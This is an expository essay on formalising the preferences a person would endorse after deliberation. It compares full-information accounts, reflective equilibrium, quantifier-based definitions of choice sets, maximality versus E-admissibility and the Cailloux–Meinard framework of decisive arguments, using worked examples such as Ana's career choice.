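# Formalising the set of preferences a person would endorse after deliberation

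## What it means to ask what a person would prefer after deliberation

In ethics and decision theory, a person's considered preferences are the ones they would hold after hearing and weighing the arguments that bear on a choice. Their shallow preferences are the ones they have before hearing any. The term "shallow" comes from Cailloux and Meinard's *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018), which uses it for the preferences people express spontaneously. The paper also uses "argument" broadly, for anything that can support a claim or weaken the support that something else gives it. Philosophers and decision theorists have tried to define considered preferences exactly, often as the set of options (things the person could choose or endorse) that survive deliberation, under some precise statement of what surviving means. Such a set can be called the considered set.

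*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) describes Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better. Lonnie's shallow preference is for milk over water. If someone explained his condition to him, he would probably reverse that preference while keeping his aim of settling his stomach. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) adds two cases in which people's desires fail in opposite directions. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, with whom she would be unhappy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it.

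These people lack a fact, but arguments can also change the preferences of someone who already has the facts, by changing what that person takes them to support. Cailloux and Meinard imagine someone who hears that one alternative should rank above another because it is better on three criteria and worse on only one. The reply is that it makes no sense to treat all the criteria equally. This reply adds no new facts about the alternatives, but it may defeat the argument for the first one.

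### Who needs the considered kind

Moral philosophers need the idea of what a person would prefer after deliberation for theories of well-being. Many of them hold that what is good for a person depends on what that person wants. The case of Lonnie's milk is an obvious problem for the simplest version of that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), few people defend the idea that satisfying any preference whatever makes up well-being. Most defenders of preference-based theories refine them, usually by counting only preferences that would survive better information or more thought.

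Welfare economists face the same problem. Economists once explained choice by the pursuit of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of better and worse, and preference became the basic notion. An economist who then judges policies by how far people get what they prefer has to decide which preferences to count. The preferences that a survey picks up may be poorly developed. In a worked example by Cailloux and Meinard, one argument is that people make no everyday decisions about biodiversity, so their preferences about it are likely to be rough. Sobel lists the economist John Harsanyi among writers who developed or endorsed an informed-preference account of a person's good.

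In decision support, an analyst helps a client with a particular choice. Recording only the client's first answers leaves the client ignorant of arguments that might have mattered, while pushing a favoured recommendation may get compliance without agreement. Cailloux and Meinard want recommendations that clients "truly endorse". They hold that the client's judgment should withstand counter-arguments, and that the client's own standard should determine whether it does. A client who has gone through this process has some reason to think the decision is better than the one he would have made alone.

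### Deliberative rationality, reflective equilibrium and full information

The formal definitions are based on informal ideas, several of them from the political philosopher John Rawls. Henry Sidgwick had described a person's good as what he would now want if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately imagined them. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, adapts this to plans of life. The rational plan for a person is the one he would choose with "deliberative rationality", which means picturing how life would go under each plan and finding the one that best fulfils his more fundamental desires. The definition assumes that he reasons without error, has complete information and is not confused about what he really wants. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Brandt, Rawls also lets people ask where a desire came from. For example, an aversion picked up in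 childhood by accidental association may weaken once they see its origin. Rawls thinks it rational to stop when further deliberation would not be worth the effort.

Reflective equilibrium, also from Rawls, concerns moral judgments in general more than choices between plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who starts from considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that fit and explain these judgments. Where the two conflict, she revises one or the other until they agree. Suppose she believes that nobody should give up a secure income for a vocation, and also that a friend who left law to teach did the right thing. She has to revise one of these beliefs, and the method does not fix in advance which. In narrow reflective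 equilibrium, she only makes the judgments she began with more coherent. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt, with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and may revise any judgment. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach that state. Some philosophers have since built formal models of the process. Cailloux and Meinard take one idea from reflective equilibrium, that an opinion which stays stable as new arguments come in has a special claim to be the person's own, and don't claim to capture the rest.

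Brandt and Railton hold what philosophers call full-information accounts. As Sobel describes them, these accounts improve the actual person's information about the world and about what each option would be like, then let the preferences of this improved self (usually only some of them) determine what is good for the actual one. Brandt developed the approach as a theory of rational desire. Railton starts from a person A and imagines A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, circumstances and history. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. Asking what A+ wants for himself would give the wrong answer, because A+ has no use for more knowledge, while A might badly need some. Lonnie-Plus, who can also see how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, would still want Lonnie to want them.

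Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, holds that values are exactly those things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. We then have to work out which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Smith (2004), in *Exploring the Implications of the Dispositional Theory of Value*, holds that when people judge something desirable, they believe they would want it if they were fully rational, meaning beyond any criticism from the standpoint of reason. As in Railton's account, the idealised person forms wants about the circumstances being evaluated, which may be quite unlike her own. All these accounts are contested. David Enoch, whom Sobel answers, argues that anyone who grounds value in desire has no good reason to move from actual desires to idealised ones. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues separately against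 Railton.

For the formal work, the important difference is between information and argument. A full-information account relies on what a better-informed version of the person would want, whereas Cailloux and Meinard ask how the actual person responds to arguments and counter-arguments. Their question is more tractable, because an analyst can present an argument to a client but cannot interview a better-informed version of her. It still involves idealisation, because no client will ever hear every relevant argument.

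### Ana's choice, and why the answer may be a set

Ana is wondering whether to leave her job. She can stay, go part-time, take a sabbatical or retrain as a nurse. Two arguments bear on her choice, one about pay and one about meaning, and each implies a ranking of all four options.

| Place | Argument from pay | Argument from meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | retrain |
| 2 | part-time | part-time |
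| 3 | sabbatical | sabbatical |
| 4 | retrain | stay |

This example is simpler than real life, where most arguments support a single claim, such as that retraining is better than staying. Each of Ana's arguments supports six claims, one for every pair of options. Ana is choosing an occupation, which Rawls uses as an example of long-term planning. If she retrains, she will come to want things she does not want now. As Rawls puts it, people in her position choose between future desires in the light of their existing ones.

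Enough deliberation might leave Ana with one answer, but nothing in the idea of deliberation guarantees that it would.

Her deliberation might end in a tie. Railton allows for this in his account. A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing, and then several alternatives are equally best for A. He thinks this makes a person's good "pluralistic" and sees no problem in it.

Or she might find that two options are not comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Many people cannot answer, and "equally bad" does not seem right either. Slightly improving one option can distinguish such cases from ties. If staying and retraining were exactly tied for Ana, one extra day of holiday in her present job should make her prefer to stay, since anything better than one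 of two tied options is normally better than the other too. If the extra day leaves her as undecided as before, the options were not tied. Deliberation resolves some of these cases by uncovering a definite preference she already had. Others could be resolved in more than one way, and some may never be resolved.

It is unclear whether Rawls thinks a person can compare every pair of plans. He begins with simple principles of choice, for example that one plan is better than another if it achieves all the same aims and at least one more. If Ana could do everything in Paris that she wanted to do in Rome, and something else she wanted to do, she should go to Paris. Often neither plan includes the other, and the principles then leave what he calls a "maximal class" of plans, from which the person must choose by deliberative rationality. Mandle and Reidy (2014), in *Deliberative rationality*, retell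 his holiday example, in which a traveller wants to see both Christendom's most famous church and its most famous museum, but one is in Rome and the other in Paris. They quote Rawls's remark that sooner or later we reach "incomparable aims". Yet in setting out deliberative rationality, Rawls assumes that the person can take any two plans and either prefer one or be indifferent, and that these preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Under that assumption, more than one plan can remain at the end only if she is indifferent between them. A formal definition has to either make this assumption or do without it.

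Finally, good arguments may support different options, and nothing may show that one of those arguments fails. Cailloux and Meinard give the example of two weather forecasts from equally credible sources, one predicting rain tomorrow and the other predicting none. Someone with no other evidence may be able to justify each prediction, although he knows that they cannot both be true. Cailloux and Meinard do not count this as incoherence, and they think part of an analyst's job is to reveal such situations. In Ana's case, "I should stay" and "I should retrain" could both withstand every argument that anyone could put to her.

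A definition that always returned one option would need a way to break these deadlocks, and the tie-breaker would not come from Ana's response to the arguments. Returning a set avoids the need for a tie-breaker but gives her less guidance, because an option's membership in the set means only that she could choose it and stand by her choice. A set that contained all four options would not help her at all.

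### The notation

A binary relation is a relation between two things taken in a fixed order, such as "is taller than" or strict preference. The notation $x \succ_{\text{pay}} y$ means that the argument from pay favours $x$ over $y$. In this notation, stay $\succ_{\text{pay}}$ part-time and, for the argument from meaning, retrain $\succ_{\text{meaning}}$ part-time. Strict preference runs in only one direction, so if $x \succ y$, then $y \succ x$ is false. A preference relation is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness fails exactly when some options are incomparable.

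"Beats" is a binary relation between options. One option beats another if the person favours it over the other in light of some argument or set of arguments. Definitions of the considered set differ in exactly what this requires.

Logicians call "for every" (written $\forall$) and "there is" (written $\exists$) quantifiers. One exception makes a "for every" claim false, and one instance makes a "there is" claim true. When a claim uses both, their order can change its meaning. On an ordinary street, "for every lock there is a key that opens it" is true, but "there is a key that opens every lock" is usually false, because it requires the same key to open all of them.

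With these pieces the central definition is short. An option is maximal if there is no option that beats it. In symbols, for a set of options $X$,

$$\text{Max}(X) = \{x \in X : \text{there is no } y \in X \text{ such that } y \text{ beats } x\}.$$

Being maximal is a weaker condition than being best. A best option is at least as good as every other, whereas a maximal option is one that no other option beats. If Rome and Paris are incomparable and nothing beats either, both are maximal and neither is best. When preferences are complete, the maximal options are the same as the best ones. The set of maximal options can also be empty, for example if the only options are A, B and C, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

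If Ana considers the argument from pay alone, her only maximal option is staying, and if she considers the argument from meaning alone, it is retraining. If she considers both, the definition must also specify whether $y$ beats $x$ when at least one argument favours $y$ or only when every argument does.

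## How quantifiers decide which options stay in the set

Ana's four options make six pairs. Her two arguments both support ranking part-time above the sabbatical, but they conflict on the other five pairs. Her considered set therefore depends almost entirely on how a definition treats conflicting arguments, and the placement of "for every" and "there is" in the definition determines that.

### Three definitions

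Let $X$ be the set of options and $A$ the set of arguments, and suppose each argument $a$ ranks all the options without ties. Here are three ways to define the considered set.

The *uncontested set* contains an option $x$ if no rival beats it on any argument:

$$\{x \in X : \forall y \in X,\ \forall a \in A,\ \text{not } y \succ_a x\}.$$

The *pairwise set* contains $x$ if, for every rival, there is some argument on which that rival does not beat $x$:

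$$\{x \in X : \forall y \in X,\ \exists a \in A,\ \text{not } y \succ_a x\}.$$

The *single-argument set* contains $x$ if there is one argument on which $x$ beats every rival:

$$\{x \in X : \exists a \in A,\ \forall y \in X \text{ other than } x,\ x \succ_a y\}.$$

Ana's uncontested set is empty. Staying loses to retraining on the meaning argument. Retraining and part-time both lose to staying on the pay argument, and the sabbatical loses to part-time on both arguments.

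Ana's pairwise set contains staying, part-time and retraining. She can defend staying against every other option with the argument from pay alone, and retraining with the argument from meaning alone. She needs both arguments to defend part-time, because it is better than staying for meaning but better than retraining for pay. The sabbatical is excluded because she has no argument for preferring it to part-time.

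Her single-argument set contains only staying and retraining. Part-time comes second on both arguments, so it never beats every rival on the same one.

The last two definitions differ only in the order of the quantifiers. (The change from "$y$ does not beat $x$" to "$x$ beats $y$" makes no difference when there are no ties.) An option is in the pairwise set if, for each rival, there is some argument under which it beats that rival. It is in the single-argument set if there is one argument under which it beats every rival. Part-time meets the first condition but not the second. The two definitions agree when there are only two options, because each option has only one rival, so a compromise can be in the pairwise set but not the single-argument set only if there are at least three options.

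The uncontested set is of limited use because, if there are no ties, it is empty unless one option comes first on every argument, and in that case the other two sets also contain only that option. The other two sets are never empty, provided there is at least one argument and finitely many options, because any option that comes first on some argument belongs to both.

New arguments affect the sets differently. The uncontested set can only shrink as Ana hears more, since an option may lose on any new argument. The other two can only grow, because a new argument may supply a missing defence but cannot remove one she already has. On these definitions, more deliberation never narrows a non-empty considered set to a smaller non-empty one unless Ana comes to think that some arguments defeat others.

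Two of the definitions fit the general formula for maximal options. The uncontested set contains the maximal options when "$y$ beats $x$" means that at least one argument favours $y$, and the pairwise set contains them when it means that every argument does. The single-argument set does not fit the formula. If Ana could choose only between part-time and staying, or only between part-time and retraining, the set would contain both options. When all three are on offer, part-time drops out because staying and retraining jointly defeat it, though neither beats it alone.

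### Maximality and E-admissibility

Decision theorists faced the same choice of quantifiers when they studied people who cannot settle on exact probabilities. Such a person has a set of probability functions, called a credal set. Each function gives a ranking of her options by expected utility (the average of the possible utilities, weighted by probability). These functions correspond to Ana's arguments.

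One rule, maximality, drops an option only if some rival has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. This rule corresponds to the pairwise set, and *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) calls it Walley–Sen maximality, after the statistician Peter Walley and the economist Amartya Sen. The other rule, E-admissibility, keeps an option only if it maximises expected utility under at least one probability function. It corresponds to the single-argument set, except that it allows ties for first place. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits this rule to the philosopher Isaac Levi and describes it as often favoured. The survey *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that under maximality, the probability function under which an option does at least as well as a rival may differ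 from rival to rival, while under E-admissibility the option must do at least as well as every rival under the same function. It also notes that E-admissibility defines the chosen set directly, without first defining a preference between options.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which someone must choose one of six decisions, with gains measured in utility. They know only that a coin's probability of landing heads is between 28% and 70%.

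| Decision | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | keeps | keeps |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | drops | drops |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | keeps | drops |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | drops | drops |

Decision 2 has the highest expected gain when the probability of heads is below 2/5, decision 3 when it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and decision 1 when it is above 2/3. Decision 5 is never the best, so E-admissibility excludes it. It comes closest at 2/5, where decisions 2 and 3 both have an expected gain of 2.4. Maximality keeps decision 5 because no single rival does better across the whole range. Even decision 3, whose gain varies least among the rivals, does worse than decision 5 when the probability of heads is 28%, with an expected gain of only 2.28.

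Decision 5 is in the same position as Ana's part-time job. It is also what a very cautious person would choose, someone who compares the lowest expected gain each decision could have and picks the decision with the highest. Decision theorists call this rule Γ-maximin. Troffaes proves that maximality always keeps the decisions this rule picks, but E-admissibility can exclude them, as it does decision 5.

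Neither rule is ad hoc. For each one, *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives conditions on a person's choices that are necessary and sufficient for her to be following it.

### Should the compromise go?

One reason to drop part-time from the set is that Ana has no single argument for it. She appeals to meaning when asked why she does not stay, and to pay when asked why she does not retrain. A critic could say that she changes her mind about what matters depending on the alternative.

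That complaint is fair if pay and meaning are competing accounts of what matters and only one can be right. Probability functions compete in this way, since the coin has at most one true probability of landing heads. But Ana may well think that each argument covers only part of what matters, in which case coming second on both is a point in favour of part-time.

Troffaes also gives a more technical argument, about randomising. Someone who takes decision 2 with probability 20% and decision 3 with probability 80% has an expected gain of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. This is better than the 2.35 from decision 5, so he suggests that perhaps decision 5 should not count as optimal. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option in this way because, under some probability function, that option's expected gain is at least as high as each rival's, and so at least as high as any average of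 them. Once the person may randomise, maximality also excludes decision 5 and selects the same options as E-admissibility.

We can't tell from the rankings alone whether this carries over to Ana, so suppose each argument also gives 10 to the option it ranks first, 0 to the one it ranks last and 3 to the sabbatical. If part-time scores 4 on both arguments, tossing a fair coin between staying and retraining beats it on both, with an expected score of 5 on pay and 5 on meaning. If part-time scores 6 on both, no lottery over her other options beats it on both. But the single-argument set drops part-time in either case, because the rankings are the same.

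The difference arises because Troffaes's credal set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, while Ana has only two separate arguments. If she also counted every way of weighting pay against meaning, part-time work with a score of 6 would come first under equal weights, since staying and retraining average 5 each. With a score of 4, it would not come first under any weighting. So the argument from randomising justifies dropping poor compromises, but the single-argument definition also drops good ones when it is applied to a handful of separate arguments.

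Tossing a coin over one's career also seems odd. The lottery is better on average, but it would leave Ana with either the same job as before or almost no salary, and a person might reasonably choose part-time work to avoid both.

The problem with the pairwise set is that it is very permissive. A single argument in an option's favour is enough to stop a rival from beating it, because the definition ignores the number and strength of the arguments on each side. If ninety-nine arguments ranked part-time above the sabbatical and one ranked it below, part-time would no longer beat the sabbatical.

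In practice, the dispute over part-time may be mostly about what counts as an argument. An analyst could offer Ana the combined argument that pay and meaning both matter and part-time does reasonably well on both. If she accepts it and ranks part-time first because of it, part-time enters the single-argument set. If she rejects it and every other way of weighing pay and meaning that would favour part-time, the case for keeping the compromise looks much weaker.

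### Unanimous and justifiable preferences

Economists have used the same quantifiers to define preferences. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, which Truman Bewley first circulated in 1986, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ only if $x$ has higher expected utility under every probability function in her set. These unanimity preferences are transitive but usually incomplete. In Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper's *Justifiable Preferences* (2011), a person weakly prefers $x$ to $y$ (regards $x$ as at least as good) if $x$ has at least as high an expected utility under at least one probability function. Justifiable preferences are complete, since every probability function ranks one option at least as high as the other, but they need not be transitive. In Ana's case, the argument from meaning justifies taking the sabbatical over staying, and the argument from pay justifies staying over going part-time, but neither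 argument justifies taking the sabbatical over going part-time.

No rival is unanimously better than $x$ exactly when $x is justifiably at least as good as each rival, so both relations lead to the pairwise set. This set contains the maximal options under unanimity preference. The uncontested set contains the best options, which are unanimously at least as good as every rival. Lehrer and Teper's relation does not lead to the single-argument set, because Ana's justification for preferring an option to one rival may differ from her justification for preferring it to another.

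Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler give one person two preference relations in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010). A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. The objective relation follows Bewley's unanimity rule, so it may leave some pairs of options unranked. The subjective relation must be complete, because she eventually has to choose. Under their axiom of caution, she favours a sure outcome over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good. Together with their other axioms, this makes her rank options by their lowest expected utility across the set of probability functions. This cautious rule picks decision 5 in the coin example. If Ana applied it to her scores,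 she would go part-time whether part-time scored 4 or 6, since staying and retraining each score 0 on one of the arguments.

Alfio Giarlotta and Salvatore Greco's *Necessary and Possible Preference Structures* (2013) studies such pairs of relations in general. The idea comes from decision support, where an analyst asks a client to compare a few options, then considers every value function (a rule that scores the options) consistent with the answers. The client necessarily prefers $x$ to $y$ if all of these functions score $x$ at least as high as $y$, and possibly prefers it if at least one does. The two relations obey joint conditions, such as that if she necessarily prefers $x$ to $y$ and possibly prefers $y$ to $z$, then she possibly prefers $x$ to $z$. Ana necessarily prefers part-time to the sabbatical and possibly prefers the sabbatical to staying, so she possibly prefers part-time to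 staying, as she does on the argument from meaning.

Ana possibly prefers the compromise, part-time, to each of its rivals, but part-time is not possibly her favourite, because no single ranking puts it first.

### Unambiguous choice

All of these theories start from probabilities or values that the theorist attributes to the person, whereas Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from choices. They want a standard of welfare for people whose choices are inconsistent, for example because they choose differently at different times or accept whichever option a form presents as the default. They call features like the time of choice or the choice of default "ancillary conditions", meaning that they may affect what the person does but an outsider judging her welfare should ignore them.

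A choice situation is a pair $(M, d)$ of a menu $M$ and an ancillary condition $d$, and $C(M, d)$ is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. The analyst first fixes a welfare-relevant domain, which is the collection of situations that will count. The person then unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x \mathrel{P^*} y \iff y \notin C(M,d) \text{ for every } (M,d) \text{ in the domain with } x, y \in M.$$

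She need not choose $x$ in all of these situations, since she may choose some third option. Bernheim and Rangel call an option in a menu a weak individual welfare optimum if she does not unambiguously choose anything else in the menu over it. These are the maximal options under $P^*$.

Suppose hearing about pay and hearing about meaning are two ancillary conditions, and under each Ana picks the available option that ranks highest on that argument. Then $P^*$ ranks part-time above the sabbatical and ranks no other pair. Her welfare optima are staying, part-time and retraining, the same as her pairwise set. More generally, Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the domain combines every menu with every condition, and a person's choices under each condition maximise some utility function, then $x \mathrel{P^*} y$ holds exactly when $x$ has higher utility than $y$ under every condition.

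The analogy is limited because an argument is supposed to bear on which option is better for Ana, while an ancillary condition by definition does not. An economist who finds that Ana chooses differently after a change of default has no reason to trust either choice over the other, but there may be such a reason if she chooses differently after hearing a good argument.

Their central result is that $P^*$ contains no cycles, even though it may fail to be transitive. This requires that every non-empty finite set of options appear as a menu somewhere in the domain, and that the person be willing to choose something in every situation. To see why, suppose that $a \mathrel{P^*} b$, $b \mathrel{P^*} c$ and $c \mathrel{P^*} a$. By the first condition, the domain includes a situation whose menu is just $a$, $b$ and $c$, and by the second, she chooses something from it. But she cannot choose $b$ when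 $a$ is available, $c$ when $b$ is, or $a$ when $c$ is, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out longer cycles. It follows that every finite menu contains at least one welfare optimum, however erratic her choices are.

The condition about menus can determine whether $P^*$ identifies a best option. In an example from the paper, someone chooses $a$ from $\{a, b\}$, $b$ from $\{b, c\}$ and $c$ from $\{a, c\}$. If only these pairs count, $P^*$ is a cycle, and we can't say which option is best for her. If $\{a, b, c\}$ also counts and she would choose $a$ from it, she no longer unambiguously chooses $c$ over $a$, so the cycle disappears and $a$ is the optimum. An economist who has seen only her choices from the pairs therefore needs a model good enough to predict what she would choose from all three.

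Bernheim and Rangel also show that, under $P^*$, anything the person chooses from a menu within the domain is a welfare optimum in that menu. Of all the relations with this property, $P^*$ makes the most comparisons. It can also count options she did not choose as optima. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes none when offered thirty flavours. No jam may be best for her, because that is what she chose from the full range, or strawberry may be, because she chose it in every simpler problem. Both count as optima when all thirty flavours are on offer.

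### Whether it decides enough

$P^*$ may leave too much open. A single contrary choice removes a comparison, so more data can only make the relation less informative, as Rubinstein and Salant (2012) point out in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*. The pairwise set is permissive in the same way.

Mandler (2014), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, makes the worry precise for a whole economy. An allocation of goods is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Mandler ranks options for each person with a close relative of $P^*$. On this ranking, $x$ is better than $y$ if, when both are available, the person sometimes chooses $x$ but not $y$, and never chooses $y$ but not $x$. He finds that slight differences in people's preferences from one setting to another can make every allocation Pareto optimal. More generally,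 the set of optimal allocations has as many dimensions as the set of all allocations. Pareto optimality then gives no basis for choosing between a policy and small variations on it. If a tax slightly distorts the market, for example, Pareto optimality gives no reason to correct the distortion.

Bernheim and Rangel had answered an earlier version of this objection. They show that as a person's choices become more consistent, welfare judgments based on $P^*$ approach those of ordinary welfare economics, so the set of optima is "almost thin" when the inconsistencies are small. A narrow strip around a line on a page has two dimensions, as Mandler's result would suggest, but it still excludes nearly all of the page. The reply seems right about large policy changes, but it does not help an economist choose between two policies inside the strip, which is the case Mandler has in mind.

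Rubinstein and Salant propose inferring more from the same data by making an assumption about how people make mistakes. In one of their examples, someone chooses from three options, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which always appear in alphabetical order. On Mondays his choices fit the ranking $c, a, b$ and on Fridays $a, c, b$. $P^*$ leaves $a$ and $c$ undecided. But suppose he goes down the list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is. Then on Mondays he passes over $a$ because it is not good enough and ends up with $c$, which must be better. On Fridays his standards are lower and he stops at $a$. Under this hypothesis, he prefers $c$ to $a$.

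In another of their examples, both of a person's reported rankings agree on a comparison that his true ranking reverses. He ranks four options as $c, b, a, d$ and then as $d, b, a, c$. Both rankings put $b$ above $a$, so $b$ is better under a unanimity rule. Now suppose that whenever he mistakenly swaps two options that are far apart in his true ranking, he also reverses everything between them. If $c, b, a, d$ were his true ranking, then his other report, which swaps $c$ and $d$, would have put $a$ above $b$, but it did not. Rubinstein and Salant show that only two true rankings fit both reports, $c, a, b, d$ and $d, a, b, c$, and both put $a$ above $b$.

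Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue for basing welfare judgments on a model of how people choose. But it is hard to know which model to believe. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, imagines two economists who agree that people pick the option that scores highest on one quantity among those that pass a threshold on another. One thinks the first quantity measures how noticeable an option is and the second how good it is, while the other thinks the reverse. They predict the same behaviour, so more data on choices cannot settle their disagreement about what is good for the person.

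Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to discard suspect choices, mainly those in which the person misunderstood the options, and apply $P^*$ to the rest. Because $P^*$ imposes a condition on every situation in the domain, removing situations can add comparisons but never remove any. Asking the person which of her conflicting choices she would rather stand by does not help by itself, because her answer is one more choice in the domain, and somebody still has to decide that it outranks the others.

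In 2016 Bernheim used this remedy to answer an earlier argument by Rubinstein and Salant about choices from lists. He replied that if there is good evidence that people choose from lists as their model describes, the same evidence is a reason to discard the choices that the list distorted. This reply works less well for the four-option example. On Rubinstein and Salant's hypothesis, both reports contain mistakes, so discarding them leaves nothing, while their model still recovers a ranking of $a$ and $b$. Bernheim would look for another setting in which the person does not make these mistakes. If there is no such setting, he doubts that the supposed true preference is more than a contrivance. The real disagreement is probably over whether a person can have a preference that none of her choices, in any setting, would express directly.

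Both sides need what Manzini and Mariotti call a "way to disrespect choice". In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira compares two candidate rules. The first defers only to choices that stay the same across contexts, and gives no answer where they vary. The second defers to choices that people make after rational deliberation, so an observer needs to know both what people chose and how they chose it. A considered set is closer to the second.

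Suppose Ana learns that the argument from pay relied on an old salary table for nurses, and she drops it. Only the argument from meaning remains, so all three definitions return retraining. If she dropped the argument from meaning instead, all three would return staying. Her reason for dropping an argument will often be another argument, like the one about the salary table, so a definition of the considered set also has to cover arguments about arguments.

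## Decisive arguments and counterarguments

Ana dropped the argument about pay because of a counterargument that the salary table was out of date. Cailloux and Meinard base their whole definition on such counterarguments. They look at the claims a person might accept, rather than comparing options directly, and ask which claims she could support with an argument that nothing would ever lead her to regard as defeated.

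### Topics, arguments and perspectives

The definition starts from a topic, which is the set of claims on which the person wants to make up her mind. If she wants a ranking, the topic contains two claims for each pair of options, such as "retraining ought to rank above staying" and the reverse. With four options, Ana's topic has twelve of these claims. (It could also include claims that two options tie, but nothing she has heard supports any of those.)

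Cailloux and Meinard allow two readings of "all" in their definition of $A$, the set of all arguments. On the pragmatic reading, $A$ contains the arguments available around the time of the decision, while on the idealistic reading it contains every argument that anyone could raise, including those that nobody has discovered yet. They expect the idealistic reading to be useful mainly to philosophers. Even on the pragmatic reading, an analyst will know only some of the arguments, partly because differently worded versions of the same thought may count as different arguments.

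A perspective is everything about the person's state of mind that determines how she would react to arguments, including her mood and the arguments she already has in mind. Hearing a new argument or forgetting an old one can move her to another perspective. The definition makes sense even if nobody can describe a perspective. Cailloux and Meinard use the notion only to allow that someone may judge the same two arguments differently at different times.

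An argument $a$ supports a claim $t$, written $a \rightsquigarrow t$, if the person thinks that she should accept $t$ provided that $a$ holds. She can therefore agree that the argument from pay supports staying and still think it a bad argument. For simplicity, the framework assumes that she never changes her mind about what supports what.

She may well change her mind about which arguments defeat which, so trumping is defined relative to a perspective. An argument $b$ trumps $a$ from perspective $p$, written $b \triangleright_p a$, if she thinks from $p$ that $b$ makes $a$ ineffective, so that $a$ can no longer support a claim or trump anything else. This depends only on her own view of the two arguments, not on whether $b$ is a good reply by some independent standard. Trumping is a strong relation, so if $b$ is a plausible argument for something incompatible with $a$ but not strong enough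 to defeat it, neither trumps the other.

The notation $b \triangleright_\exists a$ means that $b$ trumps $a$ from at least one perspective, and $b \triangleright_\forall a$ means that $b$ trumps $a$ from every perspective. In one of Cailloux and Meinard's examples, someone hears an argument that one alternative should rank above another because it is better on every listed criterion. The objection is that the list leaves out fairness, on which the first alternative is worse. This objection trumps the argument while she cares about fairness, but not if she later stops thinking it important. It therefore trumps the argument from some perspectives but not all.

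### Justifiable and untenable claims

An argument is decisive if no argument trumps it from any perspective. A claim $t$ is justifiable if at least one decisive argument supports it. With $P$ for the set of perspectives, this means

$$\exists a \in A:\quad a \rightsquigarrow t \ \text{ and }\ \forall b \in A,\ \forall p \in P,\ \text{not } b \triangleright_p a.$$

A claim is untenable if, for every argument that supports it, there is a decisive argument that always trumps that supporting argument:

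$$\forall a \in A \text{ with } a \rightsquigarrow t,\ \ \exists b \in A:\quad b \triangleright_\forall a \ \text{ and } b \text{ is decisive.}$$

The person's deliberated judgment is the set of justifiable claims in the topic.

As with Ana's options, the order of the quantifiers matters. For a claim to be justifiable, a single argument must withstand every reply from every perspective, whereas a different counterargument may trump each argument for an untenable claim. A claim that no argument supports is automatically untenable, because there is nothing to trump.

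Both definitions rely on the person's own standards, but neither describes what she currently believes. She may reject a justifiable claim because she has never heard the decisive argument for it, and she may accept an untenable one. This is why Cailloux and Meinard call claims "justifiable" rather than "justified".

### The weather forecast

The main example concerns a man who expects rain tomorrow because the forecast predicts it. From at least one perspective, he thinks an objection trumps this argument, namely that forecasts are often wrong and so are no basis for a conclusion about tomorrow. He would also accept the reply that forecasts are right more often than wrong and are therefore reliable enough, which trumps the objection. Nothing trumps the reply from any perspective.

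The forecast argument isn't decisive, because the objection trumps it from some perspective, and under the definition that rules it out even if the objection has a good reply. The reply is decisive, but it is only about forecasts in general, so it doesn't support the claim that it will rain. Therefore, none of these arguments makes the claim justifiable.

A longer argument can be decisive. Roughly, the argument is that the forecast predicts rain, and although it may be mistaken, forecasts are right more often than wrong, so the prediction is a good enough basis for expecting rain. Anyone who considers this argument has already seen the answer to the objection, so there may be no perspective from which the objection trumps it. If no other argument trumps it either, the longer argument is decisive, and the man's deliberated judgment includes the claim that it will rain tomorrow. He might have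 denied that claim if nobody had presented the longer argument to him.

Other decisive arguments are so simple that the person would accept them in any state of mind. The elaborate kind needs an assumption about how people reason, which Cailloux and Meinard call being closed under reinstatement. Suppose an objection sometimes trumps an argument, and a decisive reply always trumps the objection. The assumption is that there is then a replacement argument that supports and trumps everything the original did, is not trumped by the objection, and faces no new counterarguments.

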